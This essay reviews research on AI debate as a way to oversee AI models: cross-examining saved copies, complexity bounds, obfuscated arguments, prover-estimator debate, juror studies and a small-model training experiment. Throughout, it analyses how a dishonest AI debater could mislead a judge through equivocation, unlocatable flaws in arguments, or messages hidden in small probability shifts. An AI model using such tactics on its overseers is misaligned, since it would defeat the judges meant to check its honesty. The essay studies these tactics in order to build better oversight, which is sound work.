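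Removing context doesn't necessarily change what a model reports about its own statements. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) compares models' belief in their answers in the original conversation and in a fresh one. On one dataset, the researchers instructed two models to give false answers. In the fresh conversation, the models put 97% to 100% of these answers in the lowest category of belief, and their average scores were close to the original ones. So the models could still recognise that the answers were false when nothing in the conversation indicated it. However, a saved debater would keep its instructions to win, so it might be less forthcoming than a model without them.

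It may also matter whether the copy can see the debater's private reasoning from before the statement. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) tests models with a complex question and then a simpler one that depends on the same fact. The researchers didn't show the model its earlier reasoning when asking the second question, because otherwise they would have been testing whether it could correct itself. In a debate, notes about the intended meaning would help an honest copy avoid slips, but they would also let a dishonest debater tell its copies which reading to give.

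Consistent answers can still be wrong. In the examinations that Cohen and colleagues analysed by hand, the examined model had given at least one incorrect answer in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim. They suggest that the model may have held many false beliefs that agreed with one another. A reader of Barnes and Christiano made a similar point about people, whose mistaken beliefs often support each other. An honest opponent who knows the subject could still attack such beliefs one at a time, but a copy of the same model that shares them may find nothing to attack.

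## What complexity theory says about ambiguity and short transcripts

The case for questioning saved copies is stronger in theory than in experiments. Barnes and colleagues analyse an idealised debate in which the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. In this model, debate solves a class of questions if the debater with the correct answer has a strategy that beats every opponent. Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, can then show which questions debate cannot solve.

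### How far plain debate reaches

Irving and colleagues analyze which questions a judge can answer as the number of statements in a debate grows. Without any help, the judge can answer questions in P, which a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. If one debater makes a statement and the judge checks it, the judge can also answer questions in NP, where every "yes" answer has a short proof. For example, a completed sudoku grid proves that the puzzle has a solution. If the opponent may reply, the judge can answer questions such as whether a player has a move that beats every response. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

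A computer can reuse its memory, so a computation with little memory may still run for an exponentially long time. The proof sketch in *Debate is efficient with your time* handles such long computations by repeated halving, as in the debate about counting primes. Alice claims that a computation of 2ⁿ steps ends in a certain state (the full contents of the computer's memory) and writes down the state at the halfway point. If her claim is wrong, at least one half contains an error, and Bob picks a half that does. After *n* rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. For a computation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps, more than 10³⁰, the debate takes 100 rounds.

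Plain debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer could solve the same questions by searching through all possible debates. It tries one sequence of statements, then backs up and tries another in the same memory, until it knows who wins with best play. The search may take exponentially long, but it needs only about as much memory as one transcript, which can't be longer than the judge can read. This argument assumes that both debaters see everything that has happened, which is no longer true when one of them is a saved copy.

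### States too large to describe

Halving also requires Alice to fit a whole state in the space she has. Barnes and colleagues consider a computation of 2ⁿ steps whose state is larger than the entire transcript. The dishonest debater wrongly claims that the computation ends in state C, and can give only brief descriptions of the states along the way.

A brief description of a large state is bound to be ambiguous. If a state has a million bits and a description has 1,000, there are 2^1,000,000 possible states but only 2^1,000 possible descriptions, so each description has to cover 2^999,000 states on average.

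The honest debater can still cope in the first round. The question fixes the starting state, so only one halfway state follows from it. In the example, only one halfway state leads to C. These two states must differ in at least one bit, and the honest debater asks the opponent for that bit. If the answer matches the state that follows from the start, the opponent's halfway state can't lead to C, so the error is in the second half. If it matches the state that leads to C, the error is in the first half. (The write-up gives these two cases the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

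After another round or two, the disputed stretch of the computation may begin and end with states that are themselves ambiguous. Let X, Y and Z be short descriptions of its beginning, middle and end:

- Exponentially many states may fit description Y and follow from some state that fits X.
- Exponentially many other states may fit Y and lead to some state that fits Z.
- No state that fits Y does both.

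If the honest debater challenges the first half, the opponent says Y meant a state that follows from X, and if the honest debater challenges the second half, the opponent says Y meant a state that leads to Z. The iceberg argument works the same way, but one question was enough to separate its readings. Here, a single bit may not separate the two groups of states, and identifying Y completely could take a million answers. Barnes and colleagues conclude that the honest debater can't locate the flaw with a polynomial number of questions.

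### Asking saved copies for single bits

With saved copies, nobody has to write the states out. The honest debater can ask a copy saved at the start of the debate for, say, bit 512 of the state at step 40,000. The copy doesn't know which half of the computation the debaters later argued about, so it can't adapt its answer. Barnes and colleagues use this as follows:

1. For every bit of every state, the copies answer 0 or 1 with some probability. Unless the two are exactly equal, one answer has a probability above 50%.
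2. The likelier answers together form a complete version of the computation, as if the dishonest debater had written it down in advance.
3. Since this version leads to a wrong result, it contains a wrong step. The honest debater knows the likelier answers and picks the half with that step in every round.
4. The dispute narrows to a single step. This involves only a few bits, which the judge can read.
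5. The dishonest debater has to state those bits. If they match the likelier answers of the copies, the judge sees that the step is wrong.
6. If a bit doesn't match, the honest debater asks the copies for it until one gives the likelier answer, and shows the judge the contradiction.

A threshold of 50% is enough because the honest debater can ask the same question repeatedly, as in the iceberg debate. If the answers are split exactly evenly, both answers will soon appear, and the honest debater can show that contradiction too.

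Cross-examination of this kind raises the limit from PSPACE to NEXP. In NEXP, a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long and that a computer can check in exponential time. For example, a short program might describe a network of 2¹⁰⁰ points, and the question might be whether one can colour each point red, green or blue without giving linked points the same colour. A list of the colours would prove that one can, but it would be too long to write down. If Alice falsely claims that such a colouring exists, Bob can ask one copy of her for the colour of a point and another copy for the colour of its neighbour. Neither copy hears the other's question, so they can't adjust their answers to fit each other and have to rely on something Alice settled beforehand. Any fixed colouring gives the same colour to at least one pair of linked points, and Bob can ask about that pair.

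Complexity theorists expect NEXP to contain questions that PSPACE does not, but nobody has proved it.

### What the proof assumes

Bob has to find the faulty link among the 2¹⁰⁰ points, and the honest debater in the halving argument has to find one wrong step among 2ⁿ. Only a prover with unlimited computing power can always do this. Real debaters have limited computing power, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) is part of a line of work on protocols for such debaters.

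The honest debater also has to predict the copies' answers. The iceberg case has only a few readings, so the debater could ask the copies instead of predicting. But the large computation has exponentially many bits, and there isn't time to ask about them all.

The judge must check the last step without error and always rule against a debater caught in a contradiction. The proof concerns the best available strategies, so it doesn't show that training would find them.

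The most important assumption for ambiguity in ordinary language may be that every clarifying question has an exact meaning, as "bit 512 of the state at step 40,000" does. In the formal example, Y is ambiguous only because it leaves out most of a state that has a precise description. The honest debater in the iceberg debate has no such description to use.

### A different kind of cross-examination

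*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* uses "cross-examination" for a protocol that does more to reduce the computation debate requires than to address ambiguity. Alice writes out her whole computation or argument, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. In return, it covers a smaller class of questions, those where a person could check Alice's whole argument given enough time.

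The model treats human judgment as an oracle, which answers questions without revealing how. This suits tasks such as drafting a contract, where the correctness of a passage depends on how people would interpret it. If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, the judge needs to consult it only a fixed number of times, however long the contract is.

People don't always agree, so the paper also has a version with random answers. In its example, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and must decide which have clear flaws. For each study, she states the probability that a person would find such a flaw. If she says 75% and Bob objects, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. In this version, the debaters question each other's copies only to obtain random numbers that neither side controls, never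 to ask what a statement meant.

The number of human judgments here depends on *K*, a measure of how strongly small changes in individual judgments can affect the final answer. If *K* stays the same, this number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be huge. The protocol takes 192*d*² log 100 samples, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up. With *K* = 1, this comes to about 20 million judgments on one disputed step. The constants in the proof are probably much larger than necessary, but the result clearly doesn't show how to run a ten-minute debate.

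Pointing to one line works only if the judge can tell which earlier lines are needed to understand it. The rules of a computer program specify those lines exactly. But in an argument, line 400 might read "the displacement increases", and the line that explains which object's displacement is meant could be anywhere, or missing.

The version with random answers also gives Alice some freedom that can't make her lose the debate, because her probabilities only have to be nearly right. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, from September 2026, examines what she could do with this freedom. Suppose the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and Alice also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. She can choose evidence that establishes the bridge is unsafe and also points to poor maintenance.

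In the mathematical version, Alice shifts every probability up or down by a small amount Δ, depending on the hidden message. If Δ is below 1/(16*d*), her chance of winning hardly changes. The information she conveys grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds, until she has conveyed the whole message. With *K* = 1, the permitted shift is about 0.04 percentage points, so Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after nearly six million rounds. The danger is therefore greatest in very long transcripts.

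As a partial remedy, the paper lets Bob object to the average error over the last *W* rounds as well as to a single error. He can then expose steady shifts of around 1/(*d*√*W*). In the setting the paper analyses, an unbiased debater defending a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater with such a shift wins less than 1% of the time. However, the judge has more rounds to check.

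This case shows that checking statements one at a time can miss a pattern that is visible only across many of them. It isn't equivocation, because Alice's main claim is true and the verdict is correct. But equivocation is also visible only when statements are compared, although two are enough.

### How little the judge has to inspect

In these models, the judge doesn't have to read the whole transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* measures "debate query complexity", the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict.

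The method starts with a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, its output and its two inputs. For a circuit with *s* gates, the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. A circuit with about a million gates needs 20 bits for the gate's number and three for the values, 23 in total.

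The debaters can use the same method to do most of the judge's work. Alice writes out every step that the judge's algorithm would take on the transcript, and Bob points to a mistake. The paper uses this to show that the judge needs to read only a logarithmic number of bits for any question debate can efficiently decide. (These questions form the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some extra information that depends only on the question's length.) A matching lower limit applies if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input. The judge must then read at least log₂(*n*) bits, and choosing where to look at random can reduce this by only about three bits.

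For an input of a million bits, the paper gives a lower limit of around 20 inspected bits, whatever the complexity of the problem. The upper limit depends on the size of the judge's circuit. If the circuit has *n*³ gates, the formula gives 63 bits, which is still very few.

These numbers don't mean a person could judge a debate from three characters of text. A 250-character argument under the 2020 rules contains about 2,000 bits at eight bits per character. The 23 bits are enough because everyone knows which gate each bit belongs to and what that gate should do. Someone must also know the judge's algorithm to write it out. The paper leaves open what happens when the judge is a large language model or another system whose workings the debaters can't use in this way.

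*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) studies how many human judgments debate needs when Bob doesn't know which of Alice's claims is false. Alice divides her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. Bob picks one at random, using calculated probabilities, and they repeat this until a human can judge the result directly.

Whether this works depends on how easily a few errors could overturn the conclusion. Suppose a claim is justified if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If most papers don't actually support it, she must have wrongly listed at least one-sixth of all the papers as supporting it. A paper Bob samples from her list then has at least a one-in-four chance (1/6 ÷ 2/3) of being one of those errors. If she instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, one error would change the majority, and Bob might have to check all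 50. The protocol lets him object that this argument is too sensitive, in which case Alice loses.

The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity, or ρ. If the conclusion is false, Bob can guarantee at best a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim. In the example with two-thirds of the papers, ρ is 4. With 50 out of 99, it is 50. For an argument that needs all *n* steps to be true, ρ is *n*.

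If Alice divides her claims *d* times and ρ never exceeds its limit, Bob exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, this is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,000 repetitions give a 95% chance of catching her. If she divided each claim into 99 subclaims, checking every subclaim would take about 9.5 billion judgments. Any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box needs at least on the order of ρᵈ judgments, so a protocol that needs far fewer would have to make some other assumption. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

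### Judges who make mistakes

Human error enters the calculation in work by Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. There is no opponent in their model. A person questions one language model about a claim, as in consultancy, and each answer leads to a check that the person may carry out wrongly. They combine the two sources of error as follows:

q̄ = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

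Here *q* is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and *c* is a lower limit on the chance that the person performs the check correctly. The result, q̄, is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes the check as the person actually performs it, even if every mistake lets the claim through.

The person rejects the claim after one failed check and accepts it after enough passes. Each check limits the chance that a false claim passes, and these limits multiply. If the person accepts only once the product is at most 5%, the chance of accepting a false claim is also at most 5%. But a true claim must also pass every check, and each check gives the person another chance to make a mistake.

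Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts. Suppose there are 100 requirements and the organiser checks one at random each time. A schedule with a single conflict passes a correct check 99% of the time. To limit the chance of accepting that schedule to 5%, the organiser would need 299 perfect checks, or 302 if only 99% of them are done correctly. But 302 such checks would guarantee only a 0.99³⁰², or about 5%, chance of accepting a correct schedule. The real chance could be higher, since some mistakes do no harm, but a judge who is right 99% of the time can't offer a useful guarantee in this case.

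Smaller checks can help if each one is likely to reveal an error. Zhang and colleagues compare five short random tests of a claimed matrix product with multiplying the two matrices by hand. Each test catches a wrong product at least half the time. They aim to accept at most 5% of wrong answers and at least 90% of correct ones.

| Method | False acceptance, at most | True acceptance, at least |
|---|---|---|
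| One complete multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five short tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the short tests meet both targets, but this depends on the assumed mental effort. If the complete multiplication takes half the effort that Zhang and colleagues assume, it also meets both targets, with limits of 3.4% and 96.6%.

In the model, asking what an answer means uses up one of the limited rounds and doesn't count as evidence, although it can help the person decide what to check next.

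### A judge who misreads a sentence

None of these models includes a judge who understands a sentence differently than its writer meant it. In the circuit model, the judge applies fixed rules to bits. In models that treat human judgment as an oracle, the judgments define what is correct, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Suppose people are asked whether the iceberg's displacement increases, and they think only of the ice and say yes. In the model, "yes" is then the right answer.

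Allowing people to disagree doesn't fix this. Suppose half the raters think of the ice alone and say the displacement increases, while the other half include the air and say it doesn't. A debater who puts the probability of "yes" at 50% has predicted the raters correctly and passes the check. The protocol treats the raters' disagreement about what "iceberg" means as uncertainty about the physics.

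Equivocation also breaks the rule that *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* uses to combine smaller claims. Under this rule, if the answers to all the smaller claims are correct, the answer to the original claim must be too. In the iceberg argument, a judge can accept both steps and still reach a false conclusion. An argument with two necessary steps has a ρ of only 2, so it easily passes the sensitivity test. Bob picks each step half the time, and the judge finds nothing wrong with either.

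The model by Zhang and colleagues excludes statements without a definite truth value, but a misreading could still count as a failed check, which would lower *c*. Because *c* has to be a safe limit whatever the prover writes, and a dishonest debater can choose the wording that a non-expert is most likely to misread, a value measured on ordinary explanations would probably be too high.

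## How technical concepts change the problem

Barnes and colleagues predicted that judges are likely to misread more sentences when the concepts are new to them. They report no comparison between debates about easy concepts and otherwise similar debates about hard ones.

The prediction is plausible, but the effort of defining a concept is only part of the difficulty. Better definitions would do little about two other problems. Judges may stop following the content and go by how expert a debater sounds, and an expert may have a short, correct reason that takes an enormous amount of text to explain to a non-expert.

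### The cost of a definition

A debater can define displacement in about 40 characters of everyday language ("the volume of water an object pushes aside"). Bernoulli's principle, which came up in another of the OpenAI debates, is harder to explain. For a fluid flowing at a constant height, a debater might write, "Along a streamline in steady flow without friction, pressure is lower where the fluid moves faster." That takes about 100 of the 250 characters the 2020 rules allowed for a whole argument, and the judge may still need to know what a streamline is and what makes a flow steady.

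Engineers distinguish two kinds of "pressure" that the word in that sentence could refer to. A gauge in the wall of the pipe measures static pressure, and a tube facing into the flow measures total pressure. Under the conditions in the definition, static pressure falls where the fluid speeds up, while total pressure stays the same. A dishonest debater who writes only "pressure" can switch from one kind to the other between steps, and most judges would have no reason to suspect that there are two.

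A definition can also require further definitions. Suppose each one takes 80 characters and uses two more terms that the judge doesn't know. The first definition then requires two more, and those require four. The debater has now written seven definitions and 560 characters, more than twice the limit, without having argued anything. Most real chains of definitions reach familiar words sooner, and a debater who has defined a term once can refer back to the definition by number. Definitions therefore take up the most space at the start of a debate and in debates that keep introducing new concepts.

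The judge also can't tell whether a definition is right. A trusted reference work could help, as verified quotations did in the debates about stories. Barnes and Christiano discuss an honest argument about icebergs. One step in it would probably have lost if a judge had ruled on it, partly because nobody had worked out which Wikipedia passages could support it. To repair that step, the honest debater would have had to go back and explain gravity, buoyancy in water and buoyancy in air.

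Technical terms introduce ambiguity when someone has to explain them briefly to a non-expert. They are not especially ambiguous among experts. To two engineers, "static pressure" is clearer than most ordinary phrases because engineers agreed on its meaning long ago.

### Judges who go by other cues

A judge who can't follow the argument still has to give a verdict. Jurors face the same problem when two scientists contradict each other in court, and psychologists have used mock trials to study what jurors do.

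In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed 54 adults an hour-long video of a civil case. A worker claimed that PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. One scientist testified for him and one for the company. The researchers made four versions, varying the language and credentials of the worker's expert. In the complex version he spoke of "hepatomegaly" and "lymphoid atrophy", and in the plain version he said the chemicals caused liver and immune system diseases. Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the two versions conveyed the same information. When the expert had strong credentials, he had studied and taught at prestigious universities and published 45 articles on cancer. When his credentials were modest, he came from obscure institutions, taught at a large state university and had published far less.

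The jurors gave their verdicts individually, without discussing the case, and estimated the probability that PCBs had caused the illness.

| Testimony of the worker's expert | Credentials | Jurors | Verdicts for the worker | Average estimate that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | Strong | 12 | 91% | 96% |
| Complex | Modest | 16 | 64% | 49% |
| Plain | Strong | 14 | 64% | 53% |
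| Plain | Modest | 12 | 83% | 70% |

Cooper and colleagues found that strong credentials made an expert far more convincing to jurors when the testimony was complex. Credentials gave no advantage when the testimony was plain, and the expert with modest credentials did slightly better, though that difference was not statistically significant. They conclude that jurors judged the content when they could follow it and otherwise relied on credentials.

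The verdicts are weaker evidence for this than the paper suggests. It gives a *p*-value of .001 for the difference between 91% and 64%, but these percentages correspond to about 11 of 12 jurors and 10 of 16. With numbers that small, a two-sided Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.18, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The gap between the estimates of 96% and 49% is more convincing.

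Two copies of one AI model have the same credentials, so a debate judge would need other cues, such as confidence or an impressive vocabulary. In the table, the expert with strong credentials persuaded jurors more when he used jargon than when he spoke plainly, which Cooper and colleagues had not predicted. They suggest that jargon and credentials together may have sounded especially authoritative. If judges of AI debates react the same way, an honest debater who uses its few characters for plain definitions could lose to an opponent who doesn't define anything.

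The jurors remembered the testimony well. On average they answered 7.3 of ten true/false questions correctly, and nine of the ten questions were about what the experts had said. So a judge can pass a memory test on a technical argument and still choose a side partly by the experts' credentials. But the case was fictitious and had no known right answer, so the experiment can't show whether credentials made the jurors less accurate. The video also left out cross-examination, the usual remedy for misleading testimony.

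### Whether an opponent exposes the flaw

In 1993, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* that judges should keep unreliable science out of court. The justices argued that if some unreliable science got through, cross-examination and contrary evidence would limit the damage. The psychologist Kovera has spent much of the time since testing this assumption, and reviews the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. The experiments typically give mock jurors expert testimony based on either sound or flawed research and check whether the jurors' judgments differ.

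Cross-examination helped jurors notice some flaws in scientific evidence but not others. Austin and Kovera (2015) found that a scientifically informed cross-examination helped jurors see the problem with a study that had no control group. Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999) found no such benefit when the study had poor construct validity, meaning it didn't measure what it was supposed to. Chorn and Kovera (2019) found that cross-examination also failed to alert jurors to an unreliable psychological test.

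Of these flaws, poor construct validity is the most like equivocation. Suppose a researcher claims that a film makes people aggressive, but has measured only how loudly they talk afterwards. The evidence concerns "aggression" in one sense and the conclusion concerns it in another. A missing control group is easier to point out, because the lawyer can ask what the researcher compared the results with. If poor construct validity does resemble equivocation, ordinary cross-examination has failed to expose the flaw that matters most for ambiguity. However, lawyers in court can question only a witness who has heard the whole exchange, not a copy of the witness saved earlier.

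An opposing expert is the closest thing in court to a second debater. Levett and Kovera (2008) gave jurors a written trial transcript in which the defence expert's research was either sound or flawed. Jurors read either no opposing testimony, standard opposing testimony, or opposing testimony that directly criticised the research methods. Opposing testimony made jurors doubt both experts, whether or not the original research was sound, and even direct criticism of the methods didn't help them distinguish sound research from flawed research. A debate judge who reacted the same way would learn only that the question was controversial.

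Other experiments had better results. In Jones and Kovera (2015), the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to take jurors through the flaws and show why they undermined the conclusion, which helped the jurors. *Educating Jurors about Forensic Evidence* (Eastwood and Caldwell, 2015) tested an opposing expert on 155 mock jurors in a case where the first expert had overstated what forensic science could establish. The opposing expert successfully exposed the invalid testimony. An overstatement may be easier to correct than a flaw in study design, since the second expert can say directly that the method isn't that precise.

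Jurors can miss flaws even in a study's design. McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, varied the design of a study that an expert relied on. Jurors rated the evidence lower when the study lacked a control group, but not when it had a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result) or when the experimenter's expectations could have biased it. They also rated the defendant's guilt higher if the study without a control group had been published. Publication may have worked as a cue in the same way as credentials.

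Some of the difficulty in court comes from the lawyers. When Kovera, Russano and McAuliff (2002) asked attorneys how they would cross-examine an expert, the attorneys rarely mentioned problems with the research design, and they questioned the design of a sound study as often as that of a flawed one. An honest AI debater should do better, because it understands the subject as well as its opponent. Recursion may help too, since the judge would rule on one narrow claim at the end instead of weighing two experts' entire testimony. But none of these trials narrowed the dispute in that way, so they can't show how much recursion would help.

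### From a short reason to a very long argument

Even a patient judge with perfect definitions may not be able to follow an expert's actual reasoning. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can often be justifiably 90% confident of an answer without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An expert's concepts make the reasoning compact. The expert may trust those concepts because of long experience with similar problems, in which case there may be no tidy argument from simpler principles.

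Barnes ran into a version of this when she played both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She believed that, without friction, the water from both must squirt equally far, since otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she argued as follows:

1. Pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, if the height is the same and no energy is lost.
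2. By this principle, the pressure is higher in one pipe than in the other.
3. Higher pressure makes water squirt farther.
4. Therefore, water from that pipe squirts farther.

In one debate, one person played both debaters. She was fairly sure that the dishonest side's conclusion was wrong but couldn't find the bad step. She could hardly have misunderstood what the dishonest side meant, since she was playing it herself. Barnes and colleagues treat this kind of failure as a separate problem from ambiguity.

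The perpetual motion argument is short and persuasive, so a judge might well have accepted it. But then the judge would be choosing the more convincing of two whole arguments, which recursion was supposed to avoid. On a subject the judge doesn't understand, the false argument may be more convincing.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate obfuscated arguments with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime, using a test that doesn't reveal its factors, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them. The security of RSA encryption depends on this difficulty.

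Suppose the dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a prime factor no larger than its square root. In a slightly tidied version of Barnes and Christiano's example, the dishonest debater therefore picks a number X and claims:

1. No prime factor is smaller than X.
2. No prime factor lies between X and the square root.

Exactly one of these claims is false, and the dishonest debater chooses X so that each seems equally likely to be false. If the honest debater could always tell which half to attack, repeating the choice for about a thousand rounds would find a factor and break the encryption. If the honest debater guesses instead, the debate will almost certainly end in a range that has no factor, and the dishonest debater will win. In the earlier debate about counting primes, Bob didn't have to guess because he could count the primes in each half himself.

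The honest debater can reply that the primality test proves there is a mistake somewhere. But the dishonest debater can say there is also a mistake somewhere in the proof that the test works. In both cases, one debater says an argument is almost certainly correct at every step, and the other says it contains an error but can't say where. A judge who checks a few steps will probably find nothing wrong with either argument.

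Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that factors are much harder to find than errors in a short proof. They were more worried about physics, where, as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments that looked like honest ones for every question they had been studying. The honest arguments were also long, and two of them had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater on the final claims, and they thought requiring this was probably unreasonable.

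A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument was of this kind. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but noted that the reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may only have a feeling that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean. She also told the reader that nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in these arguments. The examples therefore show that able people could build such arguments and fail to see how to counter them, but not how often another expert would find the flaws.

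### One false step among a million

Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how a flaw can be impossible to locate even when every term is exact. A dishonest debater wants to defend a false claim F. It picks a statement A that seems 50% likely to be true, then claims both A and A → F ("A implies F", which is false only when A is true and F is false). Together these would prove F, so one of them must be false.

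The dishonest debater then picks two more statements, B and C, that also seem 50% likely, and defends A with the first pair of claims below and A → F with the second:

- 1.1: B → A
- 1.2: (B → A) → A
- 2.1: C → (A → F)
- 2.2: (C → (A → F)) → (A → F)

Exactly one of these four final claims, or leaves, is false, but which one depends on facts that neither debater knows:

| The facts | The false leaf |
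|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | 1.1 |
| A is false and B is false | 1.2 |
| A is true and C is true | 2.1 |
| A is true and C is false | 2.2 |

If A, B and C are independent and each has a 50% chance of being true, each leaf has a 25% chance of being the false one.

The dishonest debater can repeat the trick. To defend any claim P, it picks a new statement Q and makes two claims, Q → P and (Q → P) → P. If P is true, both are true. If P is false, exactly one is false: the first if Q is true, the second if not. Each round therefore doubles the number of leaves without adding a second false one. After *d* rounds there are 2ᵈ leaves, and each has a 1 in 2ᵈ chance of being false. With *d* = 20, a judge would have to check about half of the 1,048,576 leaves for an even chance of finding the error.

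Asking for clarification doesn't help the honest debater here, because each letter stands for one statement and "→" has one definition. A saved copy of the dishonest debater can say exactly what any leaf means, and will give the same answer every time. If asked which leaf is false, the copy can truthfully answer that it doesn't know. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater learned where to attack by asking about meaning, but here it already knows what every step means.

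Attempts to remove ambiguity can make this problem worse. If a debater replaces each of ten technical steps with ten steps in lay terms, the judge can understand more of the argument, but there are now 100 steps that could contain an error. An expert who could have spotted a mistake in the technical version may not recognise it in the lay version, which no longer follows the structure of the expert's reasoning.

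Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when debaters could find a flaw by searching at random, either because the argument is fairly small or because it stays correct unless it has many flaws. They expect debaters limited to polynomial time to reach only the complexity class MA, in which one side writes out a complete proof of manageable length and the judge checks it. This is far below NEXP, the class that debaters with unlimited computing power can reach with cross-examination.

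### Making the prover find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* responds to this problem by changing which debater has to locate a flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, doesn't have to say which of them is false and only assigns probabilities. With Alice as the prover and Bob as the estimator, a debate goes roughly as follows:

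1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is.
2. Alice divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely various combinations of them are to be true.
4. Alice chooses one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on the chosen subclaim until it is simple enough for a human to judge.

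Alice gains if she correctly identifies the direction of Bob's error, and loses if she gets it wrong. The larger the error she identifies, the more she gains. She can also gain during the debate if Bob's probabilities in one round are inconsistent with those in the previous round. If neither debater can find the flaw, Alice can't show that Bob's uncertainty is unreasonable, so obfuscation doesn't help her.

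In the four-leaf argument, for example, Bob knows that F is false, so he gives it a probability of zero. When Alice claims A and A → F, Bob says that exactly one is true and gives each a 50% chance. If Alice continues with A, he gives claims 1.1 and 1.2 a 75% chance each, because both are true if A is true and only one is true if A is false. These probabilities are consistent with each other, so Alice can't gain from an inconsistency between them.

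Suppose Alice now chooses claim 1.1 and says that 75% is too low. If the claim is true, Bob's error is 0.25 and she gains that amount. If it's false, she loses 0.75. Her expected gain is:

0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

She does no better by saying that 75% is too high. To gain from that, she would have to know something about where the false leaf is, and Bob could then learn to predict its location too. In ordinary recursive debate, she would have won three times out of four.

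The paper also uses code review as an example. A reviewer often can't find a bug by reading the code, but can tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests. Bob stays doubtful about the risky parts until Alice provides enough tests, even if no single test is decisive.

The guarantee assumes that an honest Alice can correctly answer every subclaim she uses and that her argument is stable, the same limit on sensitivity as in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The stability requirement is a serious restriction on technical subjects, because one bad step ruins a derivation in physics. If Alice can't find a more robust argument, Bob can give her correct derivation a low probability and she loses. The protocol is designed to reject such arguments because it can't distinguish true ones from false ones.

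Bob also needs enough computing power, which in the proof means somewhat more than Alice. The amount grows in proportion to *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each step. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and over ten billion for ten, so Alice has to divide her argument into only a few pieces at a time. The rewards can also be tiny. With five levels and a sensitivity limit of 4, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/4⁶, or 1/4,096.

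The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions, and Bob's strategy may have to depend on hers. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* removes both limitations for the same class of problems, but still requires stable arguments. An earlier preprint of the prover-estimator paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 revision fixes the error.

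None of this is meant to deal with equivocation. The protocol ends a debate by querying Alice without the debate's context, much like questioning a saved copy, but it still assumes each subclaim has one correct answer. Suppose Bob gives "the iceberg's displacement increases" a 50% chance because he can't tell which reading the judge will use. If Alice can predict the reading, she will profit from Bob's estimate even though he understands the physics perfectly.

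### A first test with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover and the estimator. They mainly used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters, and repeated the training with versions that have three and eight billion. The questions were multiple-choice and about long passages. More capable models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, took the human's place at the end of each debate.

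The estimator was trained after every batch of debates to bring its probabilities closer to the final judgments, and the prover was trained with reinforcement learning after every fifth batch. Neither clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, while the prover's average reward remained negative or close to zero and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%.

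Guan and Hou describe a fundamental mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn in training. They also write that the failures are structural and not just due to scale. Their evidence doesn't establish this, since all the models were very small by 2026 standards, and Guan and Hou themselves list limited model size and computing power among the likely causes. The eight-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training.

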